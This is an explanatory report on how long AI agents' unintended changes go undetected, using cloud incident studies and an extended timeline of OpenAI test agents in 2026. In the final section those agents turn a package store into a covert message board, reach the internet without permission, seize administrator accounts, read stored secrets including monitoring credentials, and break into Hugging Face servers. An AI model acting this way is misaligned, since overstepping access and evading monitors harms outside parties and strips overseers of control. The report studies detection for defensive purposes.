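# How long AI agents' unintended changes go unnoticed, and what reveals them

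## What counts as an unintended change, and when has it been noticed?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by operating other software, not just by replying with text. People use agents to edit code, answer customers, arrange meetings and maintain databases. Sometimes an agent also makes a change that its task did not call for or permit, such as deleting a file or overwriting a record. If the change is lasting, it is an *unintended write*. Some unintended writes are noticed within seconds, others only after weeks. The *detection latency* is the time from the write until the person or system responsible recognises that something is wrong. Engineers who run large internet services have measured something similar for years, though they do not all measure from the same starting point.

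### From a tool call to a lasting write

The model produces only text. A surrounding program, which *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) calls the *harness*, gives the model tools such as a file editor, a database connection, or a shell that runs any command typed into it. When the model's output contains a request in the agreed format (a *tool call*), the harness carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then issues the next call. On a user's own machine, the harness does this with the user's privileges, and a session can run through hundreds of such rounds. Many harnesses ask the user to approve risky steps, but Zhong and colleagues note that people who face a stream of these prompts often approve everything without checking or turn the prompts off. After the session ends, files stay as the last call left them.

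A wrong answer does no damage until somebody acts on it, and the person who asked for it can see it and doubt it first. An agent's unintended change takes effect without anyone acting on it, often in a place where the user has no reason to look. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (2025) similarly describes tool use as the point where a model's internal errors become lasting changes outside it.

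The two failures also come apart in measurement. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) defines the unintended part of an agent's work as a difference between two sets:

$$\text{unintended writes} = W \setminus A$$

Here $W$ is the set of writes that the agent made successfully during a run, and $A$ is the set that the user authorised, plus a few bookkeeping writes. A separate test of the final state determines whether the agent reached its goal. Eleven models each attempted 201 invented office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task contained a trap, such as two messages with the same subject line, or a customer's email with a linked internal ticket that the agent had no permission to touch. Of the 2,211 runs, 15.2% included at least one unauthorised write, as did 12.8% of the runs that reached the goal.

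Much of that comes from deliberately ambiguous tasks, where the benchmark counts any write before a clarifying question as a violation. On the unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of the successful runs included an unauthorised write. Neither rate applies to ordinary office work, because every task in the benchmark contains a trap, and newer models have since overtaken those tested. The benchmark does show that an agent can finish its task correctly and still change something else, so checking only the requested result will not reveal that change.

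### The clock

Six moments matter between a bad write and the end of its harm. The first is the *write*. The *first observable effect* is the earliest consequence outside the changed record, such as a web page that fails to load. The *first signal* is the earliest observation that could reveal the write and that reaches the people or monitoring programs responsible, even if no one realizes what it means. *Recognition* comes when one of them identifies a problem, *attribution* when they establish that a particular agent caused it, and *containment* when they stop the damage from spreading.

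Real cases do not always follow this order. A shop can stop sending parcels before it knows what altered its addresses, in which case containment comes before attribution. John Allspaw, an engineer who studies how people handle incidents, points out in an essay for Adaptive Capacity Labs that teams sometimes detect an incident only after it has resolved, and that they can know something is wrong long before they can identify the problem. Attribution in particular depends on what evidence survives. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) recommend that developers and deployers retain activity logs, among other things, for investigators.

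The rest of this report uses four terms from reliability work. *Site reliability engineering*, which Google started, is the discipline of treating the running of large services as an engineering problem. A *service level objective* is a target for some measured quality of a service, such as completing 99% of requests in under 100 milliseconds (an example from Google's *Service Level Objectives*). Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* defines an *alert* as a notification that a system sends for a human to read. A *page* is an alert that interrupts a person on duty and demands an immediate response.

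### An invented example

On a Monday morning, an online shop asks an agent to put the postcodes in its customer database into a uniform format. The agent does so, but it also overwrites 340 customers' delivery addresses with their billing addresses, and it mentions only the postcodes in its closing message. One of those customers has a parcel due by 18:00 on Wednesday. When it doesn't arrive, she decides to wait another day before complaining.

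| Moment | What happens | Clock time | Since the previous moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write | The agent overwrites the addresses | Monday 09:12 | |
| First observable effect | The warehouse prints a label with a wrong address | Monday 15:40 | 6 h 28 min |
| First signal | The carrier brings the parcel back | Thursday 10:05 | 66 h 25 min |
| Recognition | A clerk compares the label with the customer's order email and sees that the record is wrong | Thursday 14:35 | 4 h 30 min |
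| Attribution | An engineer finds the agent's session in the database log | Friday 11:20 | 20 h 45 min |
| Containment | The engineer cuts off the agent's access and holds all parcels for the 340 customers | Friday 12:05 | 45 min |

The whole sequence takes 98 hours and 53 minutes. The detection latency, from write to recognition, is 77 hours and 23 minutes, and most of it passes while a mislabelled parcel travels across the country and back. The shop's website stays fast throughout, so it misses no service level objective and triggers no alert.

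Someone else could report a much smaller number for the same week. Martin Check of Microsoft Azure, in O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale*, measures *time to detect* from the start of the impact on customers, even if monitoring missed it, to the moment when an operator can see the incident. By that definition, the shop's time to detect is 20 hours and 35 minutes, counted from Wednesday at 18:00, when the parcel fails to arrive. A manager who wants to know how quickly staff react might count from the returned parcel instead and get 4 hours and 30 minutes. The longest of the three figures is about 17 times the shortest.

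Security investigators start counting earlier than Azure does. Their usual measure, *dwell time*, runs from an intruder's first access to its discovery, whether or not anything has visibly gone wrong. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median of 14 days for the intrusions that Google's security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. This report measures detection latency the same way, but starts from the agent's write instead of the intruder's first access.

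One practical reason for measuring from the write is that evidence and backups expire on a schedule that begins then. Suppose the shop makes a backup every night at 02:00 and keeps each one for three days. The last copy with the right addresses dates from Monday at 02:00, so the shop deletes it on Thursday at 02:00, twelve and a half hours before the clerk looks at the label. An Azure-style time to detect of under a day would not show this loss. Kutscher describes the same problem on a larger scale, in which one kind of malware stayed in networks for nearly 400 days, while many organisations keep their logs for 90.

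Allspaw (2024) states in conference slides that an incident has no objective start or end time, which would rule out calling any one of these starting points the true one. That seems right about outages, where people have to decide what counts as impact. The time of a write is less open to interpretation, because a database log can record it to the second. The time of recognition is more open to interpretation: if the clerk had blamed the parcel on a customer's typing error, the change would still have counted as unnoticed.

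### Who notices which write

Some writes break something at once. Vanlightly's *Remediation* recounts a case from July 2025 in which Google's Gemini command-line agent failed to create a folder but carried on as though the command had worked. It moved a user's files one after another into the nonexistent folder, which destroyed them, and the user saw straight away that they were gone. Failures of this kind directly affect the person at the keyboard, or a service whose errors a monitoring program is already counting, so detection latency is short even if the agent gives no warning.

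Other writes silently corrupt data by storing a wrong value in the right format, which every program accepts. Google's monitoring guidance describes a similar problem in web services, where a server can return a success code with the wrong content. Counting error codes will not catch this, and only an end-to-end test will. In *Gray Failure*, Huang, Guo and colleagues call the general condition *differential observability*, meaning that failure detectors may register nothing while applications that depend on the system are already having problems.

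Agents similarly miss silent errors more often than explicit ones when they read the output of their own tools. In the experiment in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials and a silently corrupted result as a problem in 58.8%. The lower figure somewhat overstates how well they detected corruption, since they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had succeeded. The faults were in what the tools returned, not in what the agents wrote, so the result is only indirect evidence about whether an agent would notice its own bad write.

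The person who finds quiet corruption is usually someone who knows what the value should be, such as a customer who knows her own street or an accountant with a paper invoice. How long that takes depends on when such a person next has reason to look. Corruption can also go unnoticed at a boundary that nobody checks. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examines 22 silent failures from eight weeks of one working agent system. The longest-lasting failures were between components, for instance between the stored code and the copy actually running, rather than in the complicated components themselves.

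The remaining writes harm only an outsider. For example, an agent might move a meeting and send unwanted invitations to a partner company, email the wrong customer, or alter a record in someone else's system. Nothing is broken or incorrect inside the organisation that runs the agent, so its own monitoring has nothing to detect. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, about half of the runs with an unauthorised write, 7.6% of all runs, included one that was visible outside the workspace.

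An outsider may spot an unintended change within minutes, but the change counts as unnoticed until someone responsible for the agent recognises the problem. A reply is enough to report a misdirected email, but an outsider who finds an altered record must first work out who made the change, then find someone responsible to contact and persuade them that there is a problem.

According to the O'Reilly chapter, outages at Azure took ten times as long to detect when customers found them as when monitoring did. Some of that gap may be due to the faults themselves, since customers are left to find the ones that monitoring is bad at catching.

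### Summarising many latencies

Suppose an organisation has found seven unintended writes, with detection latencies of 2 minutes, 6 minutes, 20 minutes, 1 hour, 5 hours, 77 hours and 60 days. The mean is about 218 hours, or nine days, though none of the seven took close to that long. The median, the middle value, is 1 hour. If the 60-day case had never been discovered, the mean would have been 14 hours, more than a week shorter, and the median 40 minutes.

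Surfing Complexity's *MTTR* (2024), a blog post on the mean time to resolve incidents, uses made-up data to show how rare, very long incidents can make averages misleading. The author drew batches of 25 incident durations from a distribution with a true mean of 15 minutes and a long tail of rare, very large values, then plotted each batch's average as if it were a month's result. The averages stayed below 5 minutes for two months, rose to about 12, fell again and rose sharply in the twelfth month. A manager would have seen performance worsen, recover and then worsen sharply, although the underlying distribution never changed. The author believes that real incident durations have such a tail but offers no proof. *Incident Metrics in SRE*, by Štěpán Davidovič of Google, uses real incident data and simulations, and likewise concludes that mean times are poorly suited to judging trends or making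 decisions about incidents. Both sources examine how long incidents last, not how long they stay hidden, but the same problem affects the average of any set of times that includes a few extremely large values.

A median has the opposite fault, because it doesn't show how long the longest cases went unnoticed. Mandiant's overall median was 14 days, but its median for espionage cases was 122 days. This is a reason to report the range as well, or at least the longest time.

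A write that nobody has found yet has no detection latency, so a mean cannot include it. A median can, if such writes make up less than half of the total and each has already lasted longer than the median, though the top of the range is then unknown. The harder problem is that nobody can count the undiscovered writes. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In the reports that made clear when, or whether, the user became aware of the harm, 83% of users noticed immediately, 10% later and 8% not at all. Security researchers reported the cases in the last group, which typically involved stolen credentials. Harm that nobody notices is never reported, so the true share of immediate discoveries is probably lower than 83%.

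## How long do silent faults last in ordinary software?

Programs stored wrong values and deleted the wrong files long before people used agents to manage data. Operators of large services have recorded such faults for years, often noting who or what first noticed each one. These records give a rough idea of how long an agent's unintended write might last but, like the public reports of agent incidents, they include only faults that somebody eventually found.

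### Who finds the faults in a cloud service

Much of the evidence comes from Microsoft, which logs every incident in a central database. *Detection Is Better Than Cure* (Ganatra, Parayil and colleagues, 2023) examined 2022 incidents in 306 Microsoft services. Monitors detected 96.7% of these incidents. A *monitor* is a program that tracks a quantity, such as the share of requests that fail, and raises an incident when it crosses a set limit.

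Customer-reported incidents took about 10.7 times as long to detect as those that monitors caught, and engineer-reported ones took about ten times as long. These averages leave out the fastest and slowest 5% of cases, including the faults that stayed hidden longest. About a tenth of the customer-reported incidents took more than 46 times the monitors' average. The paper gives only ratios, but if monitors took five minutes on average, 46 times that would still be under four hours. The O'Reilly chapter reports a similar, tenfold gap at Azure, but Azure is also part of Microsoft, so the two figures may draw on some of the same incidents.

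People play a larger part in services built on generative AI. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares hundreds of thousands of incidents from Microsoft services such as Azure OpenAI, which sells access to language models, with an equal number from Microsoft's other cloud services. The generative AI incidents date from June 2020 to February 2024.

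| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among incidents from monitors | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among incidents from people | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Distinct monitors per 100 incidents from monitors | 25.9 | 74.4 |

The last row means that each monitor that fired in the AI services accounted for about four incidents on average, against 1.3 elsewhere. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a lack of variety in the monitoring, but a few oversensitive monitors that fired repeatedly would also lower the figure in that row, and the higher rate of false alarms fits that explanation too.

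Nearly half of the AI services (45.9%) were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from ones designed for other kinds of service. The services' newness could therefore explain part of the gap, and monitoring may well have improved since early 2024. Another cause of the gap will remain as the services mature. In 14.5% of the serious AI incidents, the service returned an answer without raising an error, but the answer was poor or a content filter had wrongly blocked or passed something, and users often had to point this out.

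Reports from people were also somewhat harder to route. Engineers had to pass 14.3% of them to another team, compared with 9.3% of incidents from monitors, because a monitor's ticket usually identifies the service at fault. The cause of a complaint about strange output could be faulty hardware, a bad setting, a code bug or the customer's own mistake.

The two papers disagree on the baseline. People reported 13.7% of incidents in the ordinary services that Chen and colleagues studied, but at most 3.3% in the services that Ganatra and colleagues examined. The papers cover different years and services, which may explain the difference. Both figures are shares of incidents, so neither measures the share of all faults that monitors miss.

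### Why monitors miss them

Chen and colleagues reproduce one monitor's rule, which raises a serious incident if more than 4% of calls fail over 60 minutes. A fault that breaks 2% of calls could run for months without triggering that rule. Engineers could lower the limit, but then brief, harmless disturbances would also trigger it. A fault that makes every call succeed with the wrong result would not trigger it at any limit.

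*How to Fight Production Incidents* (Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues, 2022) examines 152 serious incidents at Microsoft Teams, the company's chat and meeting service, using *postmortems*, the reviews engineers write after an incident. Detection worked in 52.0% of the cases and failed in about 36%, and for the rest the reason was unclear. The most common failure was a bug in an existing monitor (10.5% of all incidents). Another 8.6% had no monitor, and in a further 8.6% the service did not record the measurements a monitor would have needed. Only 4.6% involved a fault that monitoring could not have detected at the time.

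Code bugs and failures in services that Teams depended on took significantly longer to detect than problems with other causes. Code bugs also caused 70% of the incidents that had no monitor. That is only about nine cases, but the pattern makes sense because a code change can make a program misbehave in a way nobody thought to measure. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that, for code changes, better testing before release would help more than extra monitoring. They excluded about 35% of incidents because the postmortems were incomplete, and detection may have gone better or worse in those.

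Ganatra and colleagues classified 579 changes that engineers made to monitoring after it had missed an incident or caught it late. In 40.4% of them, the service already recorded the necessary measurement, and engineers only had to add a monitor or alert that used it. Another 18.1% added a missing measurement, and 12.8% corrected the rule for raising an alert. Detection had taken longest where no monitor or measurement existed. Of the new monitors, 45.2% checked for behaviour peculiar to one service. A general list of things to monitor would not include such behaviour, which helps explain why nobody had installed these monitors earlier.

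Services can have many monitors and still miss incorrect data. *Intelligent Monitoring Framework for Cloud Services* (Srinivas, Husain and colleagues, 2024) counted 30,920 monitors on 791 Microsoft services, about 39 per service. Engineers had added them largely by trial and error, often after an incident exposed a gap. The paper sorts what the monitors measure into eight named types and a remainder. The named types include response time, success rate, availability, capacity and data freshness. None of the eight covers whether a stored value is correct, although monitors on storage devices can catch some kinds of corruption. The overwritten addresses in the invented shop would have passed all eight types of monitor.

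Outside Microsoft the samples are much smaller. *Failures and Fixes* (Sillito and Kutomi, 2020) analysed 30 incidents, half from interviews with eight engineers and half from public reports. It counted detection as on time if it came roughly when the trouble began, and 17 of the 30 incidents were detected late. People found six of the 15 interview incidents, all of them late, generally after a team member came across the problem by accident or a user reported it. Monitors found the other nine, five of them late. The engineers mostly chose memorable incidents to talk about, so these proportions are weak evidence of how often ordinary incidents are detected late.

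In one incident, error messages about unreadable cached data appeared in the logs several hours before an alert fired, because the alert depended on slow responses, a later and more general symptom. In another, a company's database backups had been failing for some time because of a version mismatch, and the warning emails never arrived because someone had misconfigured them. The team found out when it needed a backup to recover from a different failure. No user could have complained earlier, because a broken backup affects no one until it is needed.

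### Google's deleted music, 2012

Google Music stored songs that its users had bought or uploaded. When a user deleted a song, Google's privacy policy required the company to remove the file within a reasonable time. By 2012 the program that did this was too slow for the growing service, so engineers rebuilt it. According to Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter of its book on site reliability engineering, the new version first ran on 6 February. It removed *metadata*, the small records that describe a track and point to its audio. Nothing looked wrong, so the engineers let a second stage remove the audio files too.

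On 6 March, a user reported that the player was skipping tracks that had worked before. The engineers treated it as a possible streaming problem. The next day, one of them found that a track's metadata had lost its reference to the audio. He could have just restored the reference, but he looked for the cause and found that the deletion program had removed it. The team switched the program off and wrote a quick job to count the damage. On 8 March, they found that the program had wrongly removed about 600,000 audio references belonging to 21,000 users.

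The fault went unrecognized for 30 days after the first run. The report that started the investigation arrived after 29 days, and it then took about a day to recognize the fault and attribute it. The fault was large from the start, with the first run deleting hundreds of thousands of tracks that it should have kept.

Several features of the case would have made the fault hard to notice, although Google does not say how much each contributed. The program was meant to delete very large numbers of tracks, so a large number of deletions would not have looked unusual. Listeners have little reason to complain when a player skips a missing song. The deletions were also scattered, because the fault occurred unpredictably and left most of the data intact. The program worked in stages on temporary copies of the data, and later stages relied on earlier ones having finished. As the service grew, the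 earlier stages took longer, and the program sometimes acted on copies that no longer matched each other, which programmers call a *race condition*. The engineers at first wrongly blamed a storage service.

After the incident, Google improved its monitoring to look for runaway deletion. The chapter recommends an alert on the total deletion rate across all users, set at an extreme level such as ten times the observed 95th percentile. Engineers are often reluctant to set alerts on deletions because individual users' rates vary widely from day to day, but the total is steadier.

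Users lost little music in the end despite the delay, though that was partly luck. Google restored 436,223 of the lost tracks from more than 5,000 backup tapes in just under seven days. The program had deleted the other roughly 161,000 before Google could back them up. Most of those were shop-bought or promotional songs whose originals were unaffected. The rest were users' own uploads, and Google had to prompt the software on users' devices to send them again.

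A month is not unusual for this kind of fault. Google also reviewed 19 of its data recoveries, and the hardest involved low-level corruption or deletion that came to light weeks to months after the bug's release. In its experience, most data integrity problems and account hijackings surface within 60 days. Google finds inconsistencies within 24 hours where it regularly checks stored data against rules, as in Gmail.

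### When complaints arrive but look normal

Users of Anthropic's Claude models have twice noticed a decline in quality, and the company then had to find the causes. In the first case, Anthropic opened an incident in its public status log, *Model output quality* (2025), to investigate degraded answers. On 12 September 2025, ten minutes after adding Opus 3 to the list of affected models, it wrote that it had identified the root causes and put mitigations in place. It declared the incident resolved on 17 September and published a postmortem of three separate faults.

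The second case, in spring 2026, concerned Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The models themselves had not changed. As Willison (2026) notes, the trouble lay in the harness. gu-log (2026) quotes Anthropic's dates for the three changes responsible:

| Change | Released | Undone | Days in effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default setting for how much the model reasons | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
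| Fault that kept clearing the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| Instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

The first and third were deliberate changes with an unwelcome result, while the second was a bug. Anthropic wanted to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session idle for over an hour, so that the session would resume faster. Instead, the program cleared it again at every later turn. Claude became forgetful and repetitive, but it still replied.

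Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, within days of the first change. But the complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and neither the company's own use of the product nor its tests of the models reproduced the problems at first. Each change also affected different users at different times, so together the changes looked like a general, inconsistent decline. The last column of the table therefore gives only an upper limit on how long each problem took to recognize.

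Some invented numbers show why a company with many users can receive complaints for days without learning much from them. Suppose that it normally gets $b = 400$ complaints a day, and that a fault adds $e = 20$. If the complaints are independent of each other, the normal count varies from day to day by about $\sqrt{400} = 20$, so on any one day the extra complaints are lost in the noise. After $d$ days, the excess in units of the usual variation is

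$$z = \frac{e\,d}{\sqrt{b\,d}} = \frac{20d}{20\sqrt{d}} = \sqrt{d}$$

It takes nine days to reach $z = 3$, a common threshold for taking a deviation seriously. With real complaints it would take longer, because people read each other's posts and complain in waves, which makes the normal count much more variable. A company could shorten the wait by sorting complaints by symptom or software version, if it already suspected which to separate.

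Anthropic later ran its automated code review on the changes that had introduced the caching bug. InfoQ (2026) reports that the reviewer found the bug using the Opus 4.7 model when given enough of the surrounding code, but missed it with Opus 4.6. The result is encouraging, but the company already knew that these changes contained a fault. A reviewer in daily use would also have to avoid flagging the many changes that are fine.

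### What the time to find intruders adds

Mandiant's median dwell times for intrusions are 14 days overall and 122 for espionage. These may seem like upper limits for accidental faults, because intruders try to hide. A spy may delete logs, imitate a normal user and stop work when someone starts looking, whereas a program that deletes the wrong songs, or an agent that overwrites an address, leaves whatever traces the system normally keeps.

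Concealment probably explains much of the gap between 14 and 122 days, since an intruder who wants a ransom eventually has to make himself known. But faults that nobody conceals can also last a long time. Google's deletion program lasted about twice as long as Mandiant's median intruder. Many organisations pay people and buy software to hunt for intruders, while hardly anyone is employed to look for delivery addresses that are wrong but well formed. An intruder also has to keep doing things, such as logging in and copying files, and each action is another chance to catch him, whereas a bad write can happen in a fraction of a second and then remain in the database.

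So dwell time gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on how long agents' unintended writes go unnoticed. The problem of logs expiring before anyone looks at them does apply to agents too.

### Minutes or weeks

Most faults that operators find in minutes push a metric, such as failed requests, disk use or page load time, past a preset limit. The complexity of the cause matters little. Microsoft's monitors, for example, can raise an incident long before anyone understands what caused it.

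Without such a number, discovery depends on people, and then the wait depends on how many are affected and how likely each is to look, recognise the error and report it to someone who can act. If $n$ people are affected and each sends a useful report with probability $r$ per day, the average wait for the first one is roughly

$$T \approx \frac{1}{n\,r}$$

For Google Music, $n$ was 21,000 and the wait was 29 days, which gives an $r$ of about 1 in 609,000. This estimate is very rough because it rests on a single wait, assumes that all 21,000 users were affected from the first day, and counts only the report that led to the discovery, although others may have complained without effect. Still, people may report a loss this rarely when it is easy to overlook. At the same rate, the 340 customers of the invented shop would take almost five years to produce one report.

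A missing parcel would be noticed sooner than a faulty song, because the customer knows what should arrive and when, and will ask about it if it doesn't. A listener may not play a given song for months, and may blame the network if it skips. Claude Code's users were using the product all day and complained within days, but a complaint that it is "worse than last week" is hard to verify.

Bugs in ordinary software are often easier to discover than agents' mistakes. A bug tends to repeat the same mistake across thousands of records or requests, so only one person among thousands has to notice it. An agent may make a particular mistake in only one record, so fewer people have a chance to notice it. A wrong delivery address could last until the next parcel, and a wrong date of birth in a pension file could last for decades.

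## How did OpenAI discover what its agents had written between April and July 2026?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Since at least April, OpenAI's agents had been making changes that nobody had asked for, mostly to a store of software packages inside OpenAI's research network. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August that dates many of these changes to the minute, along with the signals that could have revealed them. Six such signals reached OpenAI over eight weeks, and it connected its agents to the break-in only when the last one arrived.

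### The package store

The agents ran in *sandboxes*, isolated virtual computers that OpenAI uses for training and testing. Many tasks need extra software, so the company let agents fetch packages from an internal package store that ran JFrog's Artifactory software. Agents working on unrelated tasks used the same store, often with the same login. OpenAI intended agents only to download packages, but they could also leave files there for other agents to read.

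The earliest such file known to OpenAI dates from 20 April. It appears only in the list of events at the end of the technical report, which doesn't explain what it was. The main text starts on 8 May, with an agent that left a file in the store while trying to reach documents it needed to complete a spreadsheet. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the start of that agent's training run to 7 May, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August, so the April file probably came from a different run. The intervals below count from 20 April. Counting from 8 May would shorten each by 18 days.

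A stray file in a package store breaks nothing, and OpenAI does not say when anyone first noticed either file. Then, on 12 May, an agent that was missing a protein database left a note in the store asking others to upload it. From the following day, other agents came across such notes and began adding their own, until the store served as a message board for agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart.

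| Date | Signal | Type | What it showed | What OpenAI did | Days since the first write |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team watches an agent at work | Staff observation | Messages between agents and forbidden internet access | Not stated | 36 |
| 27 June | Alert about a port sweep | Security monitoring | Agents in a hacking test were using the store to exchange messages and reach other machines | Investigated and let the test continue | 68 |
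| 4–5 July | The store stops working | Outage | Someone had gained administrator control of the store | Took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it | 76 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in | Public disclosure | An AI agent had entered Hugging Face's systems | Asked the next day, as a customer, whether its data was affected | 87 |
| 19 July | Alert about unusual identity-related activity | Security monitoring | Unexpected behaviour in accounts linked to the store | Investigated and began stopping the test | 90 |
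| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials turn up among the agents' files | Comparison of evidence | The two companies were probably investigating the same incident | Informed Hugging Face and blocked the test | 91 |

### What staff saw in May

The first signal came around 26 May, when an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also saw cases of internet access that the rules forbade. OpenAI describes this in a single sentence of the technical report. Agents had first gained internet access through the store on 26 May, so the team may have seen the forbidden access almost as soon as it began. The first message was two weeks old by then.

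The team knew who had written the messages because it was watching an agent write them. It's much less clear whether anyone recognised a problem. OpenAI does not say what the team made of the messages or whom it told. It does say that on 5 July, 40 days later, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were unaware of the message board and of how much the communication between agents mattered.

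The first message therefore went unnoticed for either 14 days or more than 54, depending on whether one team's knowledge counts as the company's. The longer figure seems more useful because the team evidently did not stop the messages, and the people who could have ordered a wider response did not know about them.

At 20:04 UTC the same day, 26 May, agents working on an unrelated research task saved a file to a Hugging Face user's repository, and they later created an application there. The file is the earliest that OpenAI has confirmed its agents wrote to an outside platform. OpenAI has found no evidence that this contributed to the July break-in. It does not say when it discovered these writes, so how long they went unnoticed is unknown.

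### The decision of 27 June

On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of the store and created two administrator accounts, at 20:28 and 20:37. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a *port sweep*, in which a program tries to connect to many machines to find out which services they offer. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. They also worked out that the agents were using the store to leave each other messages and to reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that the test could continue.

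Within about a day of the takeover, OpenAI had traced a signal to the right agents but had not recognised that they controlled the store. The responders knew which test the activity came from, and that may even have reassured them.

OpenAI gives no reason for the advice. The port sweep may have looked like part of the exercise, since ExploitGym exists to make agents attack software, much as mass deletions would have looked normal at Google Music. The alert also concerned network traffic, while the most serious changes were inside the store. It is not public whether the responders checked the store's list of users that day, but if they had, they would probably have found two administrators that no employee had created.

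The test went on for another week. By 29 June, the agents were running their own programs inside the store. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the May observation and the June alert as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. "Failed to act on" is more accurate, because people at OpenAI saw both signs and understood at least part of what they meant.

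OpenAI now expects staff responding to the most severe alerts to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the staff on call seem to have looked for a reason to stop the test, and they let it run when they found none.

### The outage of 4 July

Late on 4 July, heavy use by the agents made the store unavailable. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert the next day. While restoring the service, responders noticed unusual activity and opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC. They found an unauthorised user, unauthorised repositories, extra programs that could run commands, and altered settings. Together these showed that someone had administrator control.

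The two administrator accounts had existed for just under nine days without setting off an alert. OpenAI found the compromise because the agents had overloaded a service that other work depended on. If the agents had written less, the service might have stayed up and the accounts might have lasted longer.

Once OpenAI recognised the compromise, it took the store offline, preserved its contents, and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt store was online at 01:16 on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after the security incident opened. OpenAI also reported the flaw that allowed the takeover to JFrog.

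The rebuild also wiped the message board, but only as a side effect. The responders of 27 June had known about the board, but the leaders in charge eight days later had not learned of it. The leaders treated the incident as a flaw in the store and did not address how separate agents had been sharing what they found. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt store came online, and had a new message board by that afternoon.

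Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined this second board for the research groups METR and Redwood Research, at OpenAI's invitation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July, or around nine a minute for over five days. All of this posting was unintended. OpenAI mentions no outage in that period and no alert until 19 July. This suggests that people do not reliably notice even a large volume of writes, and that the overload of 4 July was a fortunate accident.

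### Nine days at Hugging Face

At 04:35 on 11 July, an agent began the break-in by uploading a file to Hugging Face. By that afternoon, agents were running commands on the company's production servers. Over the next two days, they ran code on 41 of these servers, started new workloads in connected systems and edited a private code repository. They also proposed a change to the company's code, but it never reached production. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and announced it on 16 July.

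These writes therefore went unnoticed for at most about five days, counting until Hugging Face recognised the problem. Hugging Face's announcement did not name OpenAI as the source. OpenAI read it and contacted the company on 17 July, but only to ask whether the break-in had affected data that OpenAI stored there as a customer. For the next two days, nobody at OpenAI seems to have connected the attack with its own agents, although OpenAI knew that an AI agent was responsible and some of its staff had known since May that its agents were reaching the internet without permission.

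After 13 July, the agents turned to OpenAI's own research network. At 12:03 on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in accounts associated with the store, and this alert finally started an investigation. OpenAI says the activity played no part in the Hugging Face break-in and that nothing linked the two when the alert fired.

Responders took five hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping the ExploitGym runs. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. At 16:48, one agent created another administrator account, which responders deleted eight hours and seven minutes later, at 00:55 the next morning.

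Responders removed 22 administrator accounts in the first hours of 20 July. They also disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. The accounts and repositories had presumably built up since the store was rebuilt two weeks earlier.

OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face break-in to its agents later on 20 July, nine days after the first upload. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives the delay as a week, which is the time from the last day of the break-in. More than eight of the nine days passed before the alert of 19 July, and attribution took less than 36 hours after that.

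### How revoked credentials joined the two investigations

While investigating the store, OpenAI found that the agents had been storing files in somebody's account on an outside storage service, which the technical report calls Organization 1. Responders preserved those files and found that they included Hugging Face *credentials*, the passwords and digital keys that give access to a system. On 20 July, they contacted Hugging Face so that it could revoke the credentials, making them useless to anyone who had copied them.

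Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials in the agents' files while responding to its own break-in, so it knew an attacker had taken them. Willison's favourite detail of the timeline is that OpenAI discovered it was responsible for the break-in by asking for help with what it thought was a separate problem.

A matching credential is strong evidence because it is usually a long random string that two attackers would not come up with by chance. It isn't conclusive, because the agents had started from Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet, and two unrelated attackers could both have found the same one. OpenAI therefore treats the match as showing only that the companies *might* be investigating the same incident. Hugging Face then supplied two more matches. Its investigators had found the network name of OpenAI's package store and the same Organization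 1 account.

Hugging Face had evidence of the changes and some traces of their origin, while OpenAI had the store, the agents and their transcripts. The two companies were already in contact on 17 July, but a customer asking about its data has no particular reason to exchange technical evidence. It is unclear when Hugging Face first found the store's name, or whether the name would have meant anything to an outsider.

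If the agents had left OpenAI's network alone after 13 July, there would have been no alert on 19 July. Hugging Face might still have traced the attack to OpenAI through the store's name, but how long that would have taken is unknown.

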